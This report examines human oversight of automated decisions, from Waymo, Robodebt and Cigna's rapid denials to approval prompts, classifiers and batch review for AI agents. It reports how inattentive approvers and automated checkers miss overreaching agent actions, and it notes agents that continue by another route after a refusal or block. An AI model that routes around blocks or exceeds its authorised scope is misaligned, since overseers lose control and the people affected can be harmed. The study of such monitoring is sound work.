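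Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended the service. Over the whole period, it recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them unrelated to dark traffic lights. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to fetch the car.

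The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it may have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. It also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The people who might have resolved these problems were hard to reach. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one emergency crew spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

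Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Each car followed a cautious rule and, by default, stayed put when it got no response. That is usually safe for one car on a quiet street, but dozens of waiting cars can block the roads that ambulances need. A team that tests a default only on single cases can easily miss this problem.

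Waymo introduced the confirmation requests when it had fewer cars, and said after the power cut that it was adapting them to its current scale. It has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how many cars it had per remote worker or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

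Asking less often seems reasonable if the cars handle dark junctions well, though it means people check fewer individual decisions during an emergency. Instead, one person makes a single decision about the whole area, which is better than hundreds of workers answering the same question separately. Similarly, if the benefits office's new form triggers the "unfamiliar" flag on every claim, a team leader could pause automatic decisions on that form, then find and fix the cause, rather than leaving officers to discover the problem one claim at a time.

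### A handover time set by law

Article 14 of the AI Act leaves the response time and the default to the people who build and run the system. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), specifies both for automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on motorway-type roads and the driver may do something else.

When the system can't continue, it issues a "transition demand", a warning that tells the driver to take over. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre. Unless there is a severe failure, the manoeuvre can't begin until at least ten seconds after the demand started. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops or the driver takes over.

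For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop beforehand even if the driver never reacts. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about another 160 to stop, so the demand has to come more than half a kilometre ahead. The benefits office could likewise work back from the day the rent is due.

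The rules also limit distraction by requiring any on-board display that the driver is using for something else to switch off as soon as the demand starts, as UNECE explains in an earlier amendment. Each of these rules is specific enough for an engineer to test. Regulators could write them because the task is narrow and stopping is usually an acceptable fallback. Few office decisions have a fallback as good as stopping a car with its hazard lights on, and even that can be dangerous on a busy motorway.

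A driver who has been watching a film for an hour may still need more than ten seconds to understand the traffic. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. The operator has to watch a process that rarely goes wrong, which people do badly. When it does go wrong, the operator has to take over with skills that have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

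The Boeing 737 MAX is an extreme example. Software called MCAS sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. According to the EDPS, pilots knew too little about MCAS and had too little training, and they hesitated or struggled to override it. Two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

A benefits officer has more than ten seconds, but their skills can still fade if they mostly confirm or reject proposals and rarely assess a claim from the beginning. The office could have each officer decide a few complete claims a week without the model, though the 12-minute calculation doesn't include the time this would take.

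### Polish clerks who rarely said no

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could ask for. Software calculated a score from 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and length of unemployment, and recommended a profile. About 30% of people ended up in the third profile, for those with the most serious difficulties, and in practice job centres offered them little.

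Clerks could reject the software's recommendation. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics suggesting that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, and the rate was below 4% in later figures. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each case, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. The software also asked for a justification only when a clerk disagreed with it, which created a written record that a supervisor could criticise.

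Many staff were dissatisfied with the software despite the low override rate. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Some clerks adjusted the answers they entered until the software recommended the profile they wanted, which an auditor who counted only formal overrides would have missed.

Clerks also lacked information. The ministry kept the scoring rules secret and had tuned them to put a planned share of people in each profile, at first 60% in the second and 20% in each of the others. A clerk could notice that a recommendation looked odd without knowing that the formula had been tuned to meet a quota.

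Local habits made a large difference. In many areas clerks effectively left the decision to the computer, while in others they treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment. Everyone had the same software and the same right to override, so neither explains the difference. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) sorts the influences on clerks' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Most research has concentrated on reviewers' cognitive limits. A training course might address those, but it can't remove a fear of supervisors or give reviewers more time.

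Campaigners, auditors and Poland's human rights commissioner criticised the system, and in 2018 the constitutional court ruled that parliament, rather than the government, should have specified which data the tool could use. The government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019 after this criticism and the ruling, not because of overrides.

### Robodebt and the limits of correcting single cases

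Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic, with no AI and no confidence score. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their tax records. It divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then stops working and claims benefits in the second half. The student correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, or A$500 each, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and receives a demand for repayment.

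Before Robodebt, officers investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under the scheme, recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips that were years old. This removed most of the human work, and the government went from about 20,000 checks a year to about that many a week.

Several people noticed the problem. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. Colleen Taylor, an officer who worked on these debts, warned the head of the department in 2017. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside individual debts, but the department did not challenge those decisions in court and went on averaging other people's incomes. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

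The tribunal's decisions were real overrides, but the error was in the rule, so it recurred in the next case. The benefits office has the same weakness if its officers can overturn forty wrong refusals of carers without anyone changing the model. The office could let officers suspend a whole type of automatic refusal, or at least require a manager to respond when officers keep making the same correction.

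### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Cigna used software to find claims where the diagnosis was not on its list of accepted reasons for the test or treatment. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in about ten seconds.

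At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At four minutes each, they would take 20,000 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work for 60 doctors. The former executive who developed the process said that manual reviews would require hiring many more doctors.

One of the denied claims was for a US$350 vitamin D test. The patient, who is also a doctor, appealed twice, and seven months after the test an independent reviewer found it medically necessary. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a denial of this kind, so appeals could not have made up for the missing review.

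Cigna (2023) disputes this account. It says the software only matches codes, is neither AI nor an algorithm, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to Cigna, the check takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and most patients pay nothing extra if a claim is denied. It also says these denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. These points address how much harm the process did, but not what a doctor could contribute in 1.2 seconds.

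Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. Cigna had argued that it complied with its health plans because its doctors used the software. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge rejected this reading because the plan requires a medical director to make the decision, not just push a button after an algorithm has made it. The ruling decided only that the claim was plausible enough to continue. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, and the court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

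Cigna's doctors also handled cases that needed individual judgment, such as requests to approve surgery in advance. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe how Debby Day, who reviewed such cases for more than 15 years, fell behind because she checked the files. She found serious mistakes in the nurses' summaries. In one, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound, although the patient had injured a hip. Day had the authority to approve the scan, knew enough to see why it was needed, and wanted to get the decision right.

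Cigna recorded each doctor's output on a monthly dashboard. The reporters worked out a formula that reproduced the productivity scores of 87% of the doctors exactly and nearly all the rest to within two percentage points:

score = (number of cases × minutes allotted per case) / minutes worked

The dashboard allotted four minutes to a request for advance approval. A doctor who spends eight minutes on each one can't score above 50%, no matter how many hours they work. In 2020 Cigna told Day to reach at least 70% or risk losing her job. Day, who retired in 2022, asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell her.

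Cigna calls Day a disgruntled former employee. It says that its doctors are not allowed to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation, that the four minutes was an average rather than a limit, and that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing. It also argues that rushing would not favour denials, because a denial takes longer than an approval. Day and another former Cigna doctor say denials were quicker, because the nurses had already written the denial text and a doctor only had to paste it in.

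The benefits office can avoid this trap by making it take as much effort to confirm a refusal as to overturn one. If overturning requires a written reason, confirming should too. The office should also measure how often officers are right, because counting only closed claims will teach them to put closing claims ahead of deciding them correctly.

### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that better working conditions would not be enough. It examines 41 documents from around the world, including 23 passed or proposed laws, that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms.

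Much of the evidence that people are poor at correcting algorithms comes from experiments, but there are also examples from practice. Judges in several parts of the United States can overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and they often do, mostly to keep people in jail. Judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. These judges already have plenty of power to change outcomes, so giving people more power to override won't necessarily improve decisions.

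Green then argues that oversight rules also cause harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. If officials don't trust an algorithm unless people regularly correct it, or if it ignores something the decision legally depends on, they should improve it or stop using it, but adding a reviewer lets them avoid that choice.

Green's main example is a 2016 case from Wisconsin. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it can affect the sentence. The reference to judicial discretion made the court's doubts about the software seem settled when they weren't.

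Oversight also shifts blame down to the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor detective work, and the companies behind the system blamed its users. The detectives could have investigated more carefully, but their superiors chose the system, which the chief had acknowledged was wrong 96% of the time.

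Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a public agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could start only after approval. Human reviewers could still be part of the system, but the agency would have to prove their value first.

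The Cigna case fits the argument's point about legitimacy well. The law required a doctor's judgment, and a doctor's signature made the denials appear to rest on one. The argument fits less well where unaided people also make many mistakes, as in the Los Angeles debt cases. Green's test could allow a tool like the AI assistant there, because the test is whether the algorithm improves on what people do without it.

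### Can better design repair oversight?

Sterz and colleagues read the evidence as mixed. In some studies operators did catch automated errors, and researchers have learned more about what helps them do so. Green also mentions one such case, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate see a risk score from a model. An evaluation found that they overrode many of the model's errors and usually did not drop cases that the model had scored too low. They relied on more than the score, so they had some basis for disagreeing with it.

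The four conditions help show where a repair is needed. An officer who lacks information may need training on real errors, or a chance to judge the claim before seeing the proposal. Other problems lie in the job itself. Someone who has to meet a target for closed claims and also watch for unfair refusals has conflicting duties, which the office can separate. Accountability is harder to get right. Having to explain a decision makes reviewers more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand because they can't easily put their doubts into words.

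*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the same four conditions, using workshops and research on what makes work satisfying. It advises designers to make oversight a job that people can master and identify with, partly because motivated reviewers are more likely to have fitting intentions. It concedes that design may not stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly. *Don't blame me* adds that decision support can improve what an overseer knows, but that designers should make sure the overseer keeps a meaningful choice and can still prevent the harm.

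Accuracy and choice can conflict. Sterz and colleagues cite work in which a model gives the reviewer a short list of answers that has a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the list. But when the right answer is missing, a reviewer who can't go outside the list can't override the model. That may be acceptable for sorting photos, but a benefits officer should be able to write in a different answer.

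The two sides partly agree. Green accepts that research could improve oversight and calls the size of the possible gain an open question. Sterz and colleagues accept that oversight can fail completely if one of the conditions is missing. They differ mainly in what they want from the law. Green would keep the system switched off until there is evidence that its reviewers can do the job, whereas Sterz and colleagues want to make a requirement like Article 14 more precise.

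Green's order makes more sense for the benefits office, because workload is easy to check before launch. If the office has ten officers and needs 27, changing the screen won't make up the difference. The office could also program the model to stop issuing automatic refusals whenever officers have less than 12 minutes for each held claim. Managers would then have to hire more officers or give up some of the automation.

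## What happens to approval steps when AI agents take many actions?

So far the benefits office's model has made one proposal per claim, so an officer who holds the claim holds the whole decision. Suppose the office replaces the model with an agent, a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions. The agent takes 30 actions on a typical claim, and in 24 of them it only reads something, such as a bank statement or the local rent limit. The other six change something: it asks the claimant for a missing payslip, emails the landlord to confirm the rent, corrects an address, records the income, schedules a payment and sends the decision letter.

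Officers could approve each action, approve a plan in advance or check the finished claim. An officer who approves actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several of them. For example, the agent may open a claimant's medical file to check for a disability supplement, then email the landlord that the claim is late because the claimant is in hospital. The office lets the agent read medical files and write to landlords, so an officer who saw only the titles of these actions could approve both and let the agent disclose medical information. A plan would reveal the problem only if it included the wording of the email, and the agent often can't plan later steps until it has the results of earlier ones.

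Small error rates also add up. If each action has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a claim contains at least one wrong action is

1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%

### Approvals per hour

Suppose the agent needs ten minutes per claim without interruptions, so it can process six claims an hour. If every action needs approval, that means 180 prompts an hour. An officer who spends 45 seconds on each, enough to open the relevant document, needs 135 minutes to answer one hour's prompts. The prompts for a single claim take 22.5 minutes, nearly twice the 12 minutes needed to review a whole claim properly.

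If only the six actions that change something need approval, the agent produces 36 prompts an hour, which take an officer 27 minutes to review. One officer could then supervise two agents, with almost no time left for other work.

People can answer much faster than this, but they let more through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action took 142 seconds for the 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each, and blocked 60% of the unrequested actions. At that pace, an officer could answer 180 prompts in 24 minutes. Some of the approvals may have been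 sensible, though. For example, 88% of these participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

### How people answer permission prompts

Most evidence from real work concerns coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they understand these agents, answer their requests and check their work. The researchers coded the transcripts and based a survey on the recurring findings. Of the 115 practitioners surveyed, 107 answered the questions on permissions.

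About 48% of the 107 respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and another found reading and approving each one exhausting. Under a three-hour deadline, a third said they would skip reading the code and only test whether it worked.

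About 77% of them said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. Nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access, while 62% would never let an agent have sensitive data. They also cared whether an action fitted the task and whether they could reverse it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether and how the user can undo the action.

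Refusing a request can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. A benefits officer who blocks an email to a landlord may mean "not this wording" or "don't contact the landlord at all", but can't specify which with a single "deny" button.

These are self-reports from volunteers, whom the researchers found partly through their own contacts and social media. Usage data avoid some of that problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns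 compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of the agent's work between starting and stopping.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who approve less in advance also have more opportunities to interrupt.

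### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This could mean that the agent nearly always proposes something acceptable, or that people click without reading. If b is the share of bad proposals, c the share of those that users refuse, and o the share of good proposals that they refuse, then

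approval rate = 1 − (b × c + (1 − b) × o)

Nobody can tell from an approval rate whether users are careful without knowing how many proposals were bad. The rate is 97% if 3% of proposals are bad and users refuse exactly those, but it is also 97% if 20% are bad and users refuse only 15% of the bad ones and approve everything else.

Some evidence suggests that most actions proposed by agents are fine. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that an automated reviewer at OpenAI approves 99.1% of the requests it receives from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Fatigue can't explain this rate because the reviewer is software, although it may be too lenient for other reasons.

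There is also strong evidence of inattention. Anthropic paid for a test in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though testers who got through that many may have been hastier to begin with.

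The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a 97% approval rate should not reassure anyone about the reviewers.

People may pay more attention when they review larger units of work. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many of those plans because they prefer a different approach rather than because they spotted a danger, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

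### Fixed lists of permitted actions

The simplest way to reduce prompts is to list the actions that need no approval and ask about everything else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in this mode the agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without approval. Programmers can usually reverse such edits because version control keeps earlier copies. The benefits office could list the 24 reading actions, and perhaps address corrections if it keeps the old address.

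Lists of allowed actions fail as a safeguard when people make them too broad. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands (direct instructions to the computer). Many of these rules let the agent run any program written in a language such as Python, which is close to letting it do anything. Claude Code's automatic mode now ignores rules that broad.

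A list can also be too narrow. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested software that draws up a separate list for each task. The lists left out at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks with one model and 11% with another. The more restrictive model was also more precise, so an organisation has to choose between blocked work and excess permissions.

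Users may put off deciding what an agent can do, even when they can set rules in advance. One group in Yan's experiment set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 81% of them. The rules reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went through.

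### Rules over the whole sequence

A list treats an email to a landlord the same way whatever the agent did beforehand. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that rules should apply to the path, meaning the sequence of actions so far plus the proposed next one. They define a policy as a function:

probability of a violation = f(agent, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)

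An ordinary access rule is a policy that ignores the path. The purchasing rule from Besanson's SARC, which escalates orders of at least €50,000, also depends only on the proposed action as written. Instructions in the agent's prompt aren't a policy in this sense, because they make bad actions less likely but can't block any.

For the benefits office, a rule over the path could require an officer to approve any message to someone other than the claimant once the agent has opened a medical file. The software would have to record the whole path somewhere outside the agent's control. If the office runs several agents, it would also need to combine their records, because one agent could read the file and pass a summary to another that writes the email.

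Kaptein and colleagues see human approval as one action such a policy can require. The policy determines when to ask, what the reviewer sees and what the approval permits afterwards. Without that structure, approval can come too late, because the path may already contain a violation when the prompt appears. In the example, blocking the email protects the claimant from the landlord, but nobody can undo the opening of the medical file if the agent had no good reason to open it.

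The proposal reports no experiments, so its error rate is unknown. How to estimate the probabilities is still an open problem. The rules may also trigger too often. If most disability claims involve both a medical file and a letter to a landlord, officers would get a prompt for most claims and could soon stop reading these prompts too.

### Classifiers that replace most approvals

Anthropic and OpenAI have handed most approvals to a second model. In Claude Code, this model is a classifier that checks actions the fixed list doesn't cover. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it toward approval. A quick check blocks anything suspicious, and a slower one then reconsiders the blocked actions. Claude Code has used this mode by default on most individual and team plans since August 2026, and in October Anthropic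 announced the same default for most of its other apps.

In Anthropic's tests, the full process blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary work and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the examined misses, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a code change doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite its history.

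A block doesn't normally involve a person. The agent receives the refusal and a reason, then looks for a safer way to continue, although it may ask the user. The software itself asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

OpenAI's version starts with a sandbox, a closed-off area in which the agent can work freely. An automated reviewer replaces the user in deciding whether the agent may leave it, while the sandbox's limits stay the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed permission to leave. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found another way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have received 720 prompts instead of three.

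The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent did more than the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and never sees harmful actions inside the sandbox.

Such classifiers can still do better than tired people. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. The testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 it missed, so asking a person to check everything the classifier had approved would have added little in that test.

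An outside test gave much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three coding agents on 128 routine tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. The checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of legitimate actions. Replacing the checker with a stronger model didn't reliably help.

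The results of the two kinds of test probably differ because the actions were wrong for different reasons. Anthropic's testers saw commands that were obviously dangerous. In Yang and colleagues' tasks, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying to delete only the user's own. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of those actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

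A person can contribute knowledge that the request may leave out. The user who asked for the clean-up, for example, knows whose files are whose. Writing that down once is usually better than relying on the user to notice someone else's file in the fortieth approval prompt. The benefits office could begin each task with limits such as "change only this claim" and "never mention health to a landlord".

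### Agents that ask and people who review in batches

An agent can also decide when to involve a person. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. In Anthropic's sample, when Claude Code stopped on its own, it offered a choice between approaches 35% of the time and sought approval for an action 11% of the time.

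Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, but it doesn't report how often the agent failed to ask when it should have, which is the figure an overseer needs. Language models often fail to detect that they lack information, so an agent may misread a payslip and continue without asking about it.

In batch review, the agent finishes before a person looks at all its actions together. The reviewer can then see connections between actions, such as the one between the medical file and the email to the landlord, but an early mistake may already have affected everything after it. About half of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey check the result at the end. Salerno and colleagues also cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps along the way to a single confirmation at the end.

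Batches also take time to review. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners. One estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation takes three to four times as long as generating it. Another could no longer change some of his code because he couldn't trace why it worked as it did. Their teams responded by writing down more requirements first and letting automated tests reject code that broke a known rule. People could then concentrate on what the tests couldn't judge, such as whether the design made sense. The study is too small to show whether this approach catches more mistakes.

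In the benefits office, the agent could prepare its changes as a draft, and an officer could review the draft in 12 minutes before the software sent or saved anything. The agent would have to request a missing payslip earlier, because it can't continue without the answer. The office would therefore need at least two review points for claims with a missing payslip, or a standard request letter that needs no approval.

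The five designs differ most in what brings in a person and in what can still be reversed at that point.

| Design | What brings in a person | Reported errors | Can anyone still undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | An action that isn't on the list | 11% or 21% of tasks lost a needed permission, depending on the model | Yes, if the list contains only reversible actions |
| Rules over the sequence | A risky combination of past and proposed actions | None reported | The proposed action hasn't happened, but earlier ones have |
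| Classifier | Repeated blocks, or a question from the agent after a block | Missed 17% of real overeager actions (Anthropic), about 10% of invented ones (Trębacz and colleagues) and 54–93% of out-of-scope ones (Yang and colleagues) | Blocked actions never happen, but missed ones happen at once |
| Agent that asks | The agent's own uncertainty | None reported | Yes, if it asks before acting |
| Batch review | The end of a task or stage | None reported | Yes, if the software holds the changes as a draft |

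An organisation can combine these designs, as Anthropic does with a list, a classifier and an agent that asks. Much of the evidence comes from programming, where undoing a mistake is often easy. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, but nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering. An agent that writes to claimants and landlords would have a higher share of irreversible actions, because a letter can't be taken back once it is sent.

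### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

In May 2026, an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore produced ten principles for managing the risks of agents. More than 100 people from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society contributed to the consensus. Under the principle on human oversight, people can't approve every action in a long chain, so they should make decisions at defined points, which the organisation chooses according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use other AI systems to help them.

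Under the principle, developers should also use data on an agent's performance to decide when an organisation can relax its approval requirements, so that the agent earns more autonomy instead of having it from the start. Many employers treat new staff this way. Officers can then spend their time on the actions that are least understood.

The main objection is that a good record on past tasks may not carry over to new ones. Suppose officers check 299 of the agent's requests for payslips and find no mistakes. If future payslip requests resemble those, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of them will be wrong. But the office has learned almost nothing about whether the agent can safely stop a payment.

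Evidence accumulates most slowly for irreversible actions, where it matters most. If 0.8% of the agent's actions are irreversible, it takes about 37,000 actions to observe 299 irreversible ones. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1% of irreversible actions are wrong, the office would need to observe about 3,000 of them without a mistake. If the agent takes 180 actions an hour in total, this would take a year of 40-hour weeks, and an officer would have to check every irreversible action carefully.

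The record may be misleading if it consists of approvals. If officers notice only 13.6% of bad actions, as the testers did, the record will show about one seventh of the agent's mistakes. The office would then relax approval because its officers had stopped reading. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than what users want.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a stricter version of earned autonomy, in which an agent's authority widens one class of action at a time, evidence from one class doesn't count toward another, and some actions always need approval. The benefits office could stop requiring approval for payslip requests after a few hundred careful checks, start a separate count for emails to landlords, and always have an officer approve ending a payment. Someone still has to decide which actions belong in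 the same class. Payslip requests and claim refusals are both letters to claimants, but a good record with the requests is no reason to stop checking the refusals.

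## How can a team test that oversight works?

Since approval records don't show how many mistakes reviewers saw, a test has to use mistakes the team already knows about. The team can judge the result by the EDPS's standard, which calls oversight effective if human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. For the benefits office, this means fewer wrong decisions should reach claimants than if its officers did nothing.

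*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs validation, including its timing, its effectiveness and the ways it fails. The benefits office could validate its own review in stages, starting with tests that run in seconds before moving to those that take officers away from real claims. The pass marks here are examples, because the AI Act doesn't set any.

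### Routing and the default on no response

A unit test runs one small piece of software on an input with a known right answer. The office can feed invented claims through its routing code, with random sampling switched off, and check where each one ends up:

```
score 0.94, no other trigger            -> automatic
score 0.9399                            -> held, "low confidence"
score missing or not a number           -> held
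score 0.99, refusal, eviction notice    -> held, "high stakes"
officer silent for 2 days               -> team leader notified
team leader silent for 2 more days      -> interim payment, claim still held
officer changes "refuse" to "award"     -> letter and payment both show the award
```

The test with an invalid score would find a fault in the office's pseudocode. In most programming languages, comparing "not a number" with 0.94 returns "false", so the line `if score < 0.94` raises no flag and the claim goes through automatically. The tests of what happens when nobody responds need a simulated clock so that the team doesn't have to wait four days. The final test follows a decision through to the payment to check that an override takes effect.

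The office should also test what happens when a thousand deadlines expire in the same hour, because a default that works for one case can cause problems when it applies to many at once, as Waymo's did.

The code has to pass every test. It always does the same thing with the same input, so a single failure is a fault to fix.

### Calibration and escalation recall

The next stage uses a sample of claims that specialists have decided without seeing the model's proposals. The office runs the system on the sample and checks its calibration and its escalation recall, which is the share of wrong proposals that reach a person.

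With a threshold of 0.94 and no other triggers, recall, the share of mistakes that are held for review, is 52% (150 of 288). Holding the same share of claims at random, 8%, would catch about 8% of the mistakes, so the confidence score is useful. An office could reach 100% recall by holding every claim, so it should always report the share of claims held alongside recall.

The overall escalation recall can hide large differences between groups. Of the 138 mistakes among the automatic decisions, 36 concern self-employed people. If the threshold escalates 24 wrong proposals about self-employed people, the escalation recall for that group is 24 out of 60, or 40%. For everyone else it is 126 out of 228, or 55%.

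Measuring recall takes a lot of labelled claims because mistakes are rare. The model is wrong on 2.9% of claims, so the office needs a random sample of about 7,000 to find 200 wrong proposals. If the triggers together send 150 of those 200 (75%) to a person, the true recall is probably between 68% and 81%. If they send 15 out of 20, also 75%, it could be between 51% and 91%. Small groups therefore need extra labelled claims. Checking accuracy near the threshold to within two percentage points takes about 540 claims with scores close to 0.94.

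Dropping claims that are hard to label from a test makes the system look better than it is. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight setups of the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Keeping only the questions on which all eight setups agreed raised the main setup's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed. Agreement didn't guarantee a right answer, since on 191 questions all eight setups chose the same topic but the human coders had chosen a different one.

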